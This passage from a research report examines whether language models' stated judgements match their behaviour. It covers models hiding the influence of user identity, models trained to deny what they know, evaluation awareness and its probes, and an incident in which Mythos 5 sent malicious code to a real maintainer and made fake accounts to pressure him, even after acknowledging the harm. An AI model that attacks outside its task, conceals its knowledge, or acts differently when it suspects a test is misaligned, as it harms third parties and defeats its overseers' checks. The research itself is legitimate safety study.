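Asking for the description first may also have lowered sycophancy. The models wrote the graded replies after describing the user, and a model that has just described someone as seeking "emotional leverage" may continue with a cooler reply. Sycophancy might not be as low, or low at all, when nobody asks for the description.

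A separate experiment gives a clearer example of models making similar reports but behaving differently. Each model judged the intent behind a request and, in a separate run, chose how much to help on a scale from 0 (refusing) to 1 (helping directly). On malicious requests, every model put the probability of bad intent at 0.87 or more, but the antisocial model's average level of help was 0.27, compared with 0.03 for the original model.

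A similar result came from a game where the model had \$10 and could send any part of it to another player. The amount sent tripled, and the other player could return some of it. When the other player was an AI user with a record of ten generous exchanges, the prosocial model sent about \$8.60 and the antisocial model \$3.70. But when asked separately how much they would get back if they sent everything, both answered around \$15, so their answers alone would suggest that they trusted the other player equally.

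A manipulation check that works in one model may therefore fail in another, even when both started as the same model and answer the same question. The correlation between ratings and behaviour depends on how a model has learned to treat a certain kind of user, and further training can change that. For example, if an update taught a model that people who open with a credential are often trying to get around its rules, the model might still rate the cardiologist 9 but become less willing to accept the dose.

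The experimenter would need to measure the link again in every model and version. One way is to vary the cue in steps, such as no credential, medical student, nurse and cardiologist, and see whether acceptance of the wrong dose rises with the rating. If only the ratings rise, the credential affects how the model rates the user but doesn't make it more likely to accept the wrong dose. If both rise, the rating is at least a useful predictor of acceptance in that model, though the credential may have affected the two separately.

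## Influences that models do not mention, and knowledge they deny

Many current models write some reasoning before they answer. An experimenter could check this reasoning for signs that the model detected an expertise cue, without adding a question that might change the answer. If the reasoning about the digoxin dose includes "the user is a cardiologist, so", the credential probably affected the answer.

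A model's reasoning is harder to interpret when it doesn't mention the user, because who the user is can still change the answer. Asking the model directly doesn't always solve this, because a model can act on information about its user and deny having it.

### Recognised names in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, puts a logged-in user's email address into the model's context. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) used this to test whether Claude behaves differently for particular people. They inserted an email address and a short note with the user's name and employer or job, and left the task unchanged.

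The study used 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and invented ordinary Americans. The invented colleagues show how much of an effect comes from the employer alone, and the celebrities show whether fame is enough to produce it.

Each identity was paired with about 100 items on each of four tasks. Claude had to:

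- choose an action in an ethical dilemma, then say how confident it was that it would really act that way
- estimate its chance of solving a very hard exam question
- grade a chatbot's reply from 1 to 10
- respond to a request that sounds harmful but may not be

The right answer shouldn't depend on who is asking, except perhaps for the last task, where a safety researcher may have a better reason than most people to ask.

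If $y_{ui}$ is the outcome for user $u$ on item $i$, and $\bar{y}_i$ is the average for ordinary users on the same item, the shift for that user is

$$s_u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_{ui} - \bar{y}_i\right)$$

For well-known people in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and its estimated chance of solving the exam questions was 1.5 points lower. Its grades were 0.11 points lower. It also reasoned more often, by 4 points when asked for its confidence in the dilemmas and by 10 points on the borderline requests. The invented colleagues produced smaller shifts in the same direction. The celebrities hardly changed Claude's confidence in the dilemmas, so fame alone doesn't explain the effect.

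These averages are small, but some names had much larger effects. The name of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, lowered Claude's confidence in the dilemmas by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests with suspicion under Askell's name, and 14 points more likely to do so under the name of the linguist Emily Bender. Zhong and colleagues stress that these results reflect how the model reacts to a name, and that they found no evidence that anyone had sought special treatment.

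### How rarely the reasoning mentions the user

Zhong and colleagues checked whether Claude's reasoning revealed any of this by having a second language model flag any reference to who the user was. They focused on the identities with the most extreme shifts. The second model flagged 118 of 14,066 trials, or 0.84%.

That figure may be somewhat too low, because the judge saw only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which may leave out mentions of the user, and because trials without any reasoning counted as trials without a mention. But even if Claude had reasoned in only a fifth of the trials, about as often as it did for ordinary users' borderline requests, it would have mentioned the user in only about 4% of the trials with reasoning.

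Mentions are too rare to explain the largest shifts. Claude sometimes seemed to give the probability of taking the opposite action, so the researchers replaced each stated confidence $x$ with $\max(x, 100 - x)$, which always lies between 50 and 100. If a fraction $f$ of the trials contains a mention, those trials can therefore lower the average by at most $50f$ points.

For the typical combination of identity and task, the judge flagged 1 trial in 100 for mentioning the user or the possibility of a test. Those mentions could explain at most half a point. The highest rate for any combination was 7 in 100, which could explain 3.5 points, less than Askell's 5.0.

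A further experiment with reasoning switched off supports this. Askell's effect on Claude's confidence, averaged over two versions of the email address, was 4.9 points without reasoning and 5.0 with it. The user's identity can evidently affect Claude's answer even when Claude writes nothing about the user. If its reasoning about the digoxin dose didn't mention the cardiologist, that would be very weak evidence that the credential had no effect.

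### Recognition without an effect

Claude often showed that it recognised the user when asked directly. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same kind of context and asked, "What do you know about me?" It named specific achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous users, though it sometimes hedged about whether the user was the famous person.

This shows that the model can connect the name with information about the person, but not that this information affected any other answer. Claude also recalled the achievements of people outside AI, such as the racing driver Nico Rosberg, but the celebrities hardly changed its confidence in the dilemmas. A recall check would have succeeded for many people in both famous groups, although only one group had much effect. The comparison is imperfect because the recall test used Sonnet 4.6 and the dilemmas used Sonnet 5.

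An identity can also influence a model that knows nothing about the person's work. In GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, the second-largest overall shift came from "Angel Diaz", an invented person with an email address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The model had no achievements to recall, so this check would have failed. With 280 identities tested, Diaz may have ranked high by chance, and came only 37th in the tests on Claude. But an employer's name can also affect a model, and a question about the person's past work would not detect that.

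An experimenter who wants to know whether a model has inferred a user's expertise should ask about expertise rather than ask "Who is this user?" A model could fail to identify a hospital doctor from an email address but still infer that the user is a doctor.

### Names compared with stated expertise

Most experiments on deference state the credential openly. To test whether a stated credential has the same effect as a recognised name, Zhong and colleagues took 32 invented employees of leading AI companies and changed only the sentence about their work. Julio Simmons of Anthropic, for example, works on routing and caching requests in one version and builds tests of reasoning and coding in another. In a third, he "red-teams deployed Claude assistants for misaligned behavior", meaning he tries to provoke bad behaviour to find it.

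The third description also lowered Claude's confidence in the dilemmas, but Claude's reasoning was much more likely to mention the user or a possible test:

| | Named people | Stated alignment expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the user | 0.84% | up to 25% |
| Reasoning mentions a possible test | 1.5% | up to 48% |
| Shift in confidence with reasoning | -1.34 to -1.52 | -3.82 |
| Shift in confidence without reasoning | -1.07 to -1.26 | -1.70 |
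| Share of the shift that remains | 80% to 83% | 45% |

Each range for named people runs between two averages for well-known people in AI, one for each version of their email addresses. The percentages for mentions aren't strictly comparable, because those for named people are averages over all four tasks, while those for stated expertise come from the invented employees with the highest rates.

Switching off reasoning removed more than half of the shift from stated expertise, but only about a fifth of the shift from recognised names. Among the 32 invented employees, those Claude mentioned more often also tended to lower its confidence more. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the effect of stated expertise depends more on explicit reasoning, and that the two effects don't come entirely from the same mechanism.

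This seems plausible, but the description of Simmons's job does more than signal expertise. It also shows that the user looks for misbehaviour in Claude, just before a question about how Claude would behave, so it isn't surprising that Claude then mentions testing in its reasoning. The difference might therefore depend on how obviously the cue bears on the question, rather than on whether the prompt states the expertise or leaves the model to recall it. Trying job descriptions that are just as expert but less relevant would help to separate these explanations. Stated expertise also lowered confidence by 1.70 points without any reasoning, at least as much as the recognised names did, so it doesn't work through written reasoning alone.

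Still, a check that works for one kind of cue may fail for another. Suppose an experimenter finds that the statement "I am a cardiologist" reliably appears in a model's reasoning when the model accepts the wrong dose. The experimenter then replaces the statement with an email address at a heart hospital, and the address does not appear in the reasoning. It may still have affected the answer, so its absence from the reasoning does not show that the model missed it.

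A direct question could mislead in a similar way. The model might rate the user 9 in both cases, once by repeating a stated credential and once by inferring the user's job from the address. The equal ratings wouldn't show that the two cues had affected the answer about the dose in the same way. Holmov and colleagues found with their probes that a model may represent stated and implied attributes differently.

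No user in these tasks made a false claim, so the results don't show that a famous name makes a model accept one. In a small pilot, Zhong and colleagues also tried tasks with more clear-cut answers, such as judging whether another model had cheated on its task, and found no effect of the user's identity. Whether a dose of digoxin is wrong is also fairly clear-cut, at least for a model that knows the right dose.

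A name also carries information that the experimenter may not have intended. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found that cues about gender, race and socioeconomic status changed how several open-weight models represented the user's expertise, even where the models' outputs did not differ between groups. Steering along the expertise representation changed the models' answers to questions and their hiring decisions.

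When an experiment finds no difference in how a model treats two users, the model may still represent them as differently competent, and that difference might affect its behaviour in another task. An experimenter who signs the cardiologist's message with a name should therefore sign the comparison message with the same name, without the credential, or vary the names in both conditions.

### Fewer mentions in newer models

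Zhong and colleagues also tested 24 models from six families with Askell, two invented Anthropic employees and two ordinary Gmail users as the user. With Askell as the user, 22 of the 24 were less confident in the dilemmas than with the Gmail users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. Most also gave lower grades. No model shifted significantly in the opposite direction.

The effect did not consistently shrink or grow in newer versions, but they mentioned the user much less often. GLM-4.6 referred to who the user was in 64% of its reasoning traces, Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, and the latest Claude and GPT models tested in less than 3%. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mentioned the user or a possible test in fewer than 2% of traces, although their behaviour still changed significantly.

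Gemini 3.5 Flash was the exception among the recent models, with mentions of the user in 63% of its traces. This suggests that the decline isn't inevitable as models become more capable.

Part of the decline could come from changes in how companies summarise their models' reasoning before outsiders can read it. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because mentions also became less common in the GLM and DeepSeek models, whose weights are public.

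An experimenter who read Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning might reasonably have expected it to show when a user's identity mattered, but would have found almost nothing in Claude Opus 4.7's reasoning.

### A model trained to deny what it knows

If a model's reasoning doesn't mention an influence, we can still ask the model about it, but its answer may be false. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Gemma 2 9B to act as though they knew the user's gender while denying that they knew it.

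The training set had 500 examples in which the user asked about themselves and the best answer depended on gender. For example, if a user asked how much iron they needed each day, the version trained for female users recommended 18 mg and the version for male users 8 mg. The users never stated their gender, so the model had to infer it from the pattern of answers. Another 150 examples taught it to refuse when users asked what their gender was. The researchers mixed in about ten times as much unrelated conversation, because training on a few narrow examples can leave traces in the activations that are unrealistically easy to read.

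They then tested the models on 400 questions with two possible answers, where the user's gender determined which was right. The models did about as well as the original Gemma did when the prompt stated the user's gender, so they had clearly learned to use the information.

To measure what different methods could recover, the researchers gave the evidence to an auditor, a smaller language model that had to guess the user's gender. These are the results when the user had asked for their gender directly:

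| What the auditor saw | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the model's reply | 50% |
| Also a reply produced with noise added to the activations | 57% |
| Also words that the activations favoured in a middle layer | 66% |
| Also descriptions of features active in a middle layer | 87% |
| Also the model's continuation of a reply begun by the researchers | 95% |
| Also text that the model wrote in the user's place | 98% |

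Asking the model directly did no better than guessing, which would be right half the time. The two most successful methods didn't need access to the activations. They got the model to write text in which its trained refusal no longer applied, and that text revealed the gender almost every time.

The information behind the model's advice was also available for describing the user, but the refusal kept it from appearing. The 95% result also helps to rule out the possibility that the model had learned to give certain kinds of advice and, separately, to refuse a certain question, without holding any information about the user. In that case, it shouldn't have been able to state the right gender once its reply had been started for it.

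Replies to ordinary requests didn't necessarily reveal it either. When users asked about subjects where gender rarely matters, such as posture at a desk, the auditor was right 52% of the time from the replies alone. Adding descriptions of the active features raised this to 85%. With feature descriptions from the original Gemma instead, the auditor was right 50% of the time, so the information came from the extra training.

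Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, later tested another method on these models. Like Choi and colleagues, they trained a language model to answer questions about activations, but they used a much wider range of training material. They then gave it the gender model's activations from prompts such as "What gender do you have on file for me?", to which the gender model gives an uninformative reply. The trained model identified the gender more often than earlier activation-based methods did.

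The reader's reliability depended on its training, though. A version trained only on questions about system prompts was right 91% of the time with the best learning rate (how far each training step changes the model) and 65% with the next best. The reader also tends to answer even when it has little evidence. An experimenter who used a reader to check a model's denial would need to know how often the reader is wrong about users for whom the answer is known.

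### What a trained denial can show about other models

The gender model proves that a model can use information about its user and deny having it. So when a model says it can't tell how expert its user is, that doesn't prove that expertise played no part in the answer. In Cywiński and colleagues' experiment, a model that assumed its user was a woman was just as likely to deny knowing the user's gender as one that assumed a man, so the denial didn't show which assumption the model was making.

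The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary models deny what they know. The model denied its knowledge because the researchers trained it to, with examples of the refusal they wanted. Llama-3.1-70B, as described earlier, answered questions about gender poorly without such training, but in that case the researchers couldn't establish that the model had a belief to hide.

The model also acquired this information in an unusual way. It learned in training to treat every user as a woman, or every user as a man, rather than inferring gender from what the user wrote. This is closer to a default than to a response to a cue, so if the model says that nothing in the conversation reveals the user's gender, it may well be right. But if a user writes "I am a cardiologist", the credential is in the text, and a model that denied having seen it would be obviously wrong.

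Cywiński and colleagues point out that information a model learns in longer and more varied training may be more spread out and so harder to recover. Karvonen and colleagues call their own test cases simplified and narrow. Success rates may therefore be lower for ordinary models than those in the table, even if ordinary models also deny their knowledge less often.

Some released models conceal information. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) argue in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that models built by researchers to hide information may be a poor guide to dishonesty that arises in other ways. They studied Qwen3 models, whose Chinese developer trained them to censor politically sensitive subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. These models often make false statements about these subjects but sometimes answer correctly, which suggests they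 have the knowledge.

After a model answered, the researchers asked it whether its response contained anything inaccurate or biased. This worked fairly well for Qwen3-32B, although the model also reported errors in some truthful answers. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, from the same family, reported errors more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones, so its reports were misleading.

Both models did better when the researchers presented the response as another model's and asked them to assess it. They then judged nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini, which has no such censorship. The Llama models that Deas and McKeown tested also did better when asked about a text's author than about "me".

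An experimenter could ask the model about "the writer of this message" instead of "me", which may avoid some politeness and some trained refusals. But the check then becomes a reading exercise that an outside reader could do equally well.

The experimenter can also get around a refusal by writing the start of the model's reply, such as "The user's medical knowledge, from 1 to 10, is". But a model that has formed no estimate of the user's knowledge will still produce a number, so the experimenter again needs to compare it with the rating given when the prompt omits the credential.

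## Asking how much is at stake

An experimenter can change what depends on the answer instead of who is asking. The user with the wrong digoxin dose might write "I'm revising for an exam" in one version of the message and "my patient starts on it tonight" in another. As a check, the experimenter asks the model to rate the stakes from 1 to 10.

An expertise rating can usually be checked against a fact. If the message says the user is a cardiologist and the model calls them a novice, the model is wrong. But if the model rates the stakes of the patient's first tablet at 6, nobody can say the right answer was 8, so the experimenter can only check that the rating is higher for the patient than for the exam.

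Even this comparison can mislead, because "stakes" covers several things. One sensible definition is the extra harm to expect if the answer is wrong,

$$S = \sum_k \left[P(k \mid \text{wrong answer}) - P(k \mid \text{right answer})\right] h_k$$

where $h_k$ is the harm done by outcome $k$. Suppose a death counts as 100 and no other outcome matters. Suppose also that a wrong answer about the dose raises the risk of a death by 0.01 percentage points if the user is revising, by 1 point if a pharmacist will check the prescription, and by 30 points if the user is treating a relative at home. Then $S$ is 0.01, 1 and 30 (the numbers are invented). The worst outcome is the same each time, so a model that rates severity could give all three a 10. The experimenter would think the model had missed the difference, when it had only answered a different question.

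The formula also adds up harm regardless of who suffers it. A model may be more careful with a patient's life than with the user's own, and a single rating would not show the difference.

A cue about stakes can also be an expertise cue. Someone who writes "my patient" is probably a clinician, and the model may defer for that reason. The worked experiment later in the report therefore varies stakes and expertise separately.

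### Wordings and what they presuppose

The wording of the question affects which part of the stakes the model reports, and it can also suggest an answer:

| Question | What it presupposes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How serious could the consequences be? | There are consequences, perhaps serious ones | "Could" invites the worst case, however unlikely |
| How likely is it that a wrong answer would hurt someone? | A wrong answer might hurt someone | Leaves out how badly |
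| What, if anything, depends on the answer? | Very little | The model chooses what to list |
| Describe the situation in one sentence. | There is a situation to describe | The model may leave the stakes out |

Asking a model "How serious could the consequences be?" after a trivia question may lead it to invent a consequence, much as asking for a story about the user led the Llama models to pick a gender. Asking it to "Describe the situation in one sentence" avoids this, but a judge then has to decide whether the description mentions anything serious. A description that leaves out the danger, such as "A doctor is confirming a dose of digoxin", would not show that the model had missed it.

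The experimenter can ask several of these questions in separate branches, and also ask each one about a message with nothing at stake. If the question about consequences gets a 7 for a pub quiz and a 9 for the patient, most of that 9 comes from the question. If the one-sentence description mentions the patient's safety in only one version, that is better evidence that the model detected the difference, because the question didn't hint at it.

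### GPT-4o's labels for high-stakes messages

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, wanted a low-compute way to flag conversations in which a model's output could do serious harm. They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, which required thousands of messages labeled for stakes.

The researchers had GPT-4o invent pairs of situations, one with high stakes and one with low, and write messages that people in those situations might send. GPT-4o then rated each message's stakes from 1 to 10 and its own confidence in that rating on the same scale. The researchers dropped messages with a stakes rating from 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8. They tested the probes on six collections of existing texts, including medical notes and social media posts, which they had scored and filtered in a similar way.

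Each pair of situations was based on one of 17 factors. Some fit the usual idea of stakes, such as permanent harm, financial consequences and effects on large numbers of people. Others were about the user. The most common was emotional or cognitive vulnerability, and another was lack of domain expertise. So a situation may be labelled high-stakes partly because the user lacks expertise. That is defensible, since a layperson is less likely to catch a mistake. But if an experimenter used a probe trained on these labels as a check, adding "I am a cardiologist" might lower the measured stakes even though the danger to the patient was the same.

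To test the labels, members of the team rated 20 texts from each of the six collections themselves, with two people rating each text. After they had sorted the scores into high and low, the two people agreed on 78% of the texts, and a person agreed with GPT-4o on 87%. About half of this agreement could be luck, because half the texts in each collection had high-stakes labels. A standard correction is

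$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If $p_e$ is 0.5, $\kappa$ comes to about 0.55 for two people and 0.73 for a person and GPT-4o, where 1 would be perfect. For a collection of prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, which often depend on cultural background, two people agreed only 58% of the time. That gives a $\kappa$ of 0.17, and with so few texts it could easily be chance.

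These figures are probably too favorable, because the raters had designed the study and saw only texts that GPT-4o had found clear. A typical stakes manipulation may well fall in the 4-to-7 range that the researchers discarded.

### Probes compared with asking

McKenzie and colleagues compared the probes with models that they simply asked to classify a conversation as high-stakes or low-stakes. These are average AUCs over the six collections, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

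| Model | Probe on its activations | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.877 or 0.916 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.913 | 0.945 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.916 | 0.929 or 0.970 |

The paper gives two different figures for how well asking each Llama model worked. By either figure, asking the 70B model worked better than probing it, unlike in the projects on programming skill and age. The probes also did about as well as models of 8 to 12 billion parameters that the researchers had trained for the task, while using roughly a millionth of the computation. With false alarms limited to 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best of the other methods caught 55%.

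Asking worked this well partly because the researchers prepared the question carefully. Models often refused to answer, so the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to two fixed answers instead of letting it reply freely. They also tried four wordings on separate data and picked one for each model, which made a large difference for small models. Letting a model reason first raised Gemma-3-12B's score from 0.908 to 0.959 but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's from 0.970 to 0.928. An experimenter who uses one question for every model probably won't match the scores in the table.

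All these scores measure agreement with GPT-4o's reading of a text. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may "simply learn to replicate GPT-4o's specific interpretation". They did not steer Llama with the probe's direction, or test whether its replies to users changed with the probe's score. Their result is therefore about what the text says and what Llama's activations retain of it, and doesn't show that Llama estimates the stakes when it answers a user. When the researchers asked Llama directly, it was reading someone else's conversation.

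The probes picked up more than vocabulary. A classifier based on word counts did much worse than the probes on the six collections, whereas a similar classifier had done as well as the probes for education in Llama 2. But single words could still cause errors. One person asked whether it was wrong to have used the emergency exit to collect a food delivery. The probe classified this as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

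A side test came closest to measuring behaviour. It used five sets of prompts that sometimes lead Llama-3.3-70B to deceive. Deception rose with GPT-4o's stakes score in two sets, fell in one and showed no clear relation in the other two. In one of those two, the score was much more closely related to how hard the prompt pressed the model to lie than to whether the model lied. A high stakes score may therefore partly reflect pressure on the model rather than danger to anyone.

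### Asking whether a conversation is a test

Asking a model how much is at stake might lead it to infer that the situation is serious when it hadn't before. The best evidence on this kind of inference comes from a related question, whether the model is being tested.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) studied how well models can tell tests from ordinary use. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports that leading models in that study had an AUC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for people. But an AUC depends only on how a model ranks the conversations. A model that gave every ordinary conversation a 90% chance of being a test, and every test 95%, would have a perfect AUC even though it rated every conversation as probably a test. To find out whether the question creates suspicion, a researcher needs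 to know how often the model labels ordinary conversations as tests.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models suspected a test's hidden purpose, both unprompted and when asked. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave eight models simulated cybersecurity exercises designed to show whether the models would attack people outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 raised the possibility of this hidden purpose in its reasoning in 2% of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it named that purpose, sometimes along with others, in 45%.

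The question may have led Mythos 5 to work out something it had never considered, or it may have suspected this all along without writing it down. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* gives some support to the second possibility. It reports that researchers found signs of unwritten suspicion in the activations of an earlier version, Mythos Preview, in about 29% of test transcripts. The 45% figure doesn't show which possibility is right, because every exercise did have the hidden purpose. Asking the same question after an ordinary cybersecurity task would show how often Mythos 5 gives that answer when it is false. The pub quiz is the equivalent control for the question about stakes.

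The question "How serious could the consequences be?" mixes how dangerous the subject is with how much depends on this particular answer. A model can recognise that digoxin overdoses kill people without thinking that anything depends on its answer. The rubric in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the belief that a question comes from an exam or benchmark and the belief that the user is testing the model. A student's homework question might prompt only the first belief.

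### Probes for test awareness

Researchers can use a probe instead of asking the question, but then they have to choose which examples of tests to train it on. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B that almost perfectly separated benchmark questions from messages people had sent to a chatbot. But when she rewrote the real messages as multiple-choice questions or structured problems, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in academic language without changing the layout had almost no effect, so the probe had mostly learned the layout.

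Training on both kinds of text in both layouts reduced the error from 94.5% to 7.2%. The new probe also recognised all the conversational test items, but it may have just learned what their dataset looks like. The items were opening lines of dialogues from a single dataset, and an opening line need not contain any sign of a test.

Matching prompts more closely helps control for layout, but someone still has to choose the wording that differs between them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair have the same task, style and length, and differ only in wording that suggests a test or ordinary use.

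Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much this choice of wording matters. He wrote six ways of presenting a task as a test and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, and built a probe from each of the 36 pairs of wordings, keeping the tasks identical. He compared the probes' scores in four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. With one pair, larger models seemed more aware of being tested (a correlation of 0.94 between score and size). When he kept the test wording but changed the description of ordinary use, larger models seemed less aware (-0.82). Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in scores.

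Adding more test items would barely have helped. Noël estimates that the reliability of comparisons between models, where 1 is perfect, would be 0.021 with unlimited items and one pair of wordings, and 0.541 with unlimited wordings. If the same holds for questions about stakes, an experimenter who can collect 1,000 ratings should use 20 wordings on each of 50 messages rather than one wording on 1,000 messages.

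Noël's finding may not hold to the same extent here, because Noël varied the prompts used to build probes and compared different models. An experimenter usually compares two versions of a message in one model and asks the same question after both. As with asking for assumptions before a reply, the question's wording biases this comparison only if it affects one version more than the other, and trying several wordings would reveal that.

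### When the answer changes but the behaviour does not

In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity exercise, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The model had described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise, but the maintainer had nothing to do with it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

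Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation. They made up to 16 edits to the model's summary of its work so far, making it increasingly clear that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The edits varied the stakes by changing whether anyone would be hurt. In some runs the model continued its task, and in others the researchers asked it about the maintainer instead, as in a separate branch.

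After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but its rate of attack didn't fall. Even with all 16 edits, it continued in all 25 runs. With 25 runs, the true rate of stopping could be as high as about 11%. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

The facts about the maintainer changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions. The separate question was useful because it showed that the model could read the edits in a long summary and draw the right conclusion when asked. Without it, one might think the model had overlooked the edits. Sigall and Mills gave this reason for allowing manipulation checks when a result is null. The experiment with the explicit instruction also showed that text in the summary could change what the model did.

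The number of models that show this gap depends on the question. When asked whether attacking would harm a real person, six of seven models said yes in circumstances where they often attacked. When asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. The attacks were the same in both comparisons, so the difference must come from the answers. The word "harm" may have prompted a cautious yes from models that were unsure whether the maintainer was real, or the models may have been thinking of other people who used the software.

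Neither question measures how high the model thinks the stakes are. Saying that an attack would harm someone, or that it is out of bounds, is closer to a moral judgement. It leaves out how much harm the model expects, how likely that harm is, and how it compares with failing the task. A model could call both a white lie and a sabotaged power station harmful. It could also estimate the harm accurately and attack anyway.

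The models also made this judgement outside the task. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model may have formed no view of the harm until someone asked. Statements models make during a task can match their actions better. In a simulated replay of a different incident, Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

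In the runs with all 16 edits, Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 their questions after every turn. The longer it had spent on the attack, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help it finish the exercise. But another model, which saw only the results of Mythos 5's actions, judged that they counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs and supported a link in only one. The researchers see this as a sign of motivated reasoning, in which the model favours conclusions that let it continue.

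In a long task, a stakes rating taken at the start may be out of date by the time the model acts. The experimenter should branch off to ask for a rating at several points, including one just before the action the rating is meant to explain.

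## Whether models can report why they answered as they did

After a model has agreed with the cardiologist's wrong dose, the experimenter can ask it "How expert is this user?" or "Did the user's expertise affect your answer?" The model can answer the first question by reading the conversation, but to answer the second it would have to know what it would have said without the credential, which isn't in the conversation.

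The experimenter can use a separate branch of the conversation to ask the model how expert the user is. Asking whether the user's apparent expertise influenced the answer has to wait until the model has answered, because the separate branch contains no answer to explain. With the answer already in its context, the model may produce a rationalization, a report built to fit that answer rather than drawn from what caused it.

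### How people explain their own behaviour

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked why they did something, people use a theory about what usually causes such behaviour. They say that something influenced them if it seems a plausible cause, and otherwise they say it didn't. They can therefore be right about their reasons without having observed them, as long as the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

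One of the experiments they describe, by Valins and Ray (1967), used people who were afraid of snakes. The participants saw slides of snakes and slides of the word "SHOCK", which came with an electric shock, while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The fake heartbeat sped up for the shock slides but not for the snakes. Afterwards, they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had been told the sounds meant nothing. But when the researchers asked how frightened they were of snakes, their answers did not reflect the change.

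A researcher who used that question as a manipulation check would have concluded that the fake heartbeat did nothing. Nisbett and Wilson reviewed comparable studies and found that in most of them, people's reports did not differ significantly even though their behaviour or physiology had changed. They also asked the investigators how closely people's reports matched their behaviour. Three still had the data, and the correlation was close to zero in each case.

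The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people often work out their attitudes by looking at what they have done. In an experiment by Bem and McConnell (1970), people wrote essays against their own opinions, and their opinions moved towards what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as the old one, while a control group remembered accurately. Bem thought people infer their attitudes this way only when their internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable" (quoted in Greenwald, 1975).

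Psychologists still dispute how widely Nisbett and Wilson's conclusions apply. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called their review selective. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) noted that no research programme was continuing their work, although their article was perhaps the most cited in the recent study of consciousness.

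### A model reading its own answer

A chatbot that can see its own earlier answer can easily do what Bem described. Suppose a user states no job and asks why people with kidney disease need less digoxin, and the model replies with a paragraph on renal clearance and serum concentrations. If the experimenter then asks how expert the user is, the model may give a rating of 8, because people who get such replies are usually clinicians. If it had replied in everyday language, it might have given the same user a 4. The experimenter would find that high ratings go with technical replies and might conclude that the model adapts its replies to its users, even though the replies had produced the ratings.

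If Bem's condition also holds for models, the risk is greatest when the expertise cue is subtle. When the cue is an email address or a few technical words rather than a stated credential, the model's own answer may be the clearest sign of the user's expertise in the conversation.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) found models making this kind of inference about their sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The researchers asked four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models judged by the style of the sentence, which the prompt had determined. They nearly always answered "high" when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, whatever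 the real setting, and "low" when it asked for a factual one.

Temperature is unusually hard for a model to detect, though. The software applies it when picking a token, after the model has computed its activations, so the tokens are the only evidence of it. A credential can also affect the activations, and a model that can't report its temperature might still be able to report something about that effect.

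### Explanations that leave out the cue

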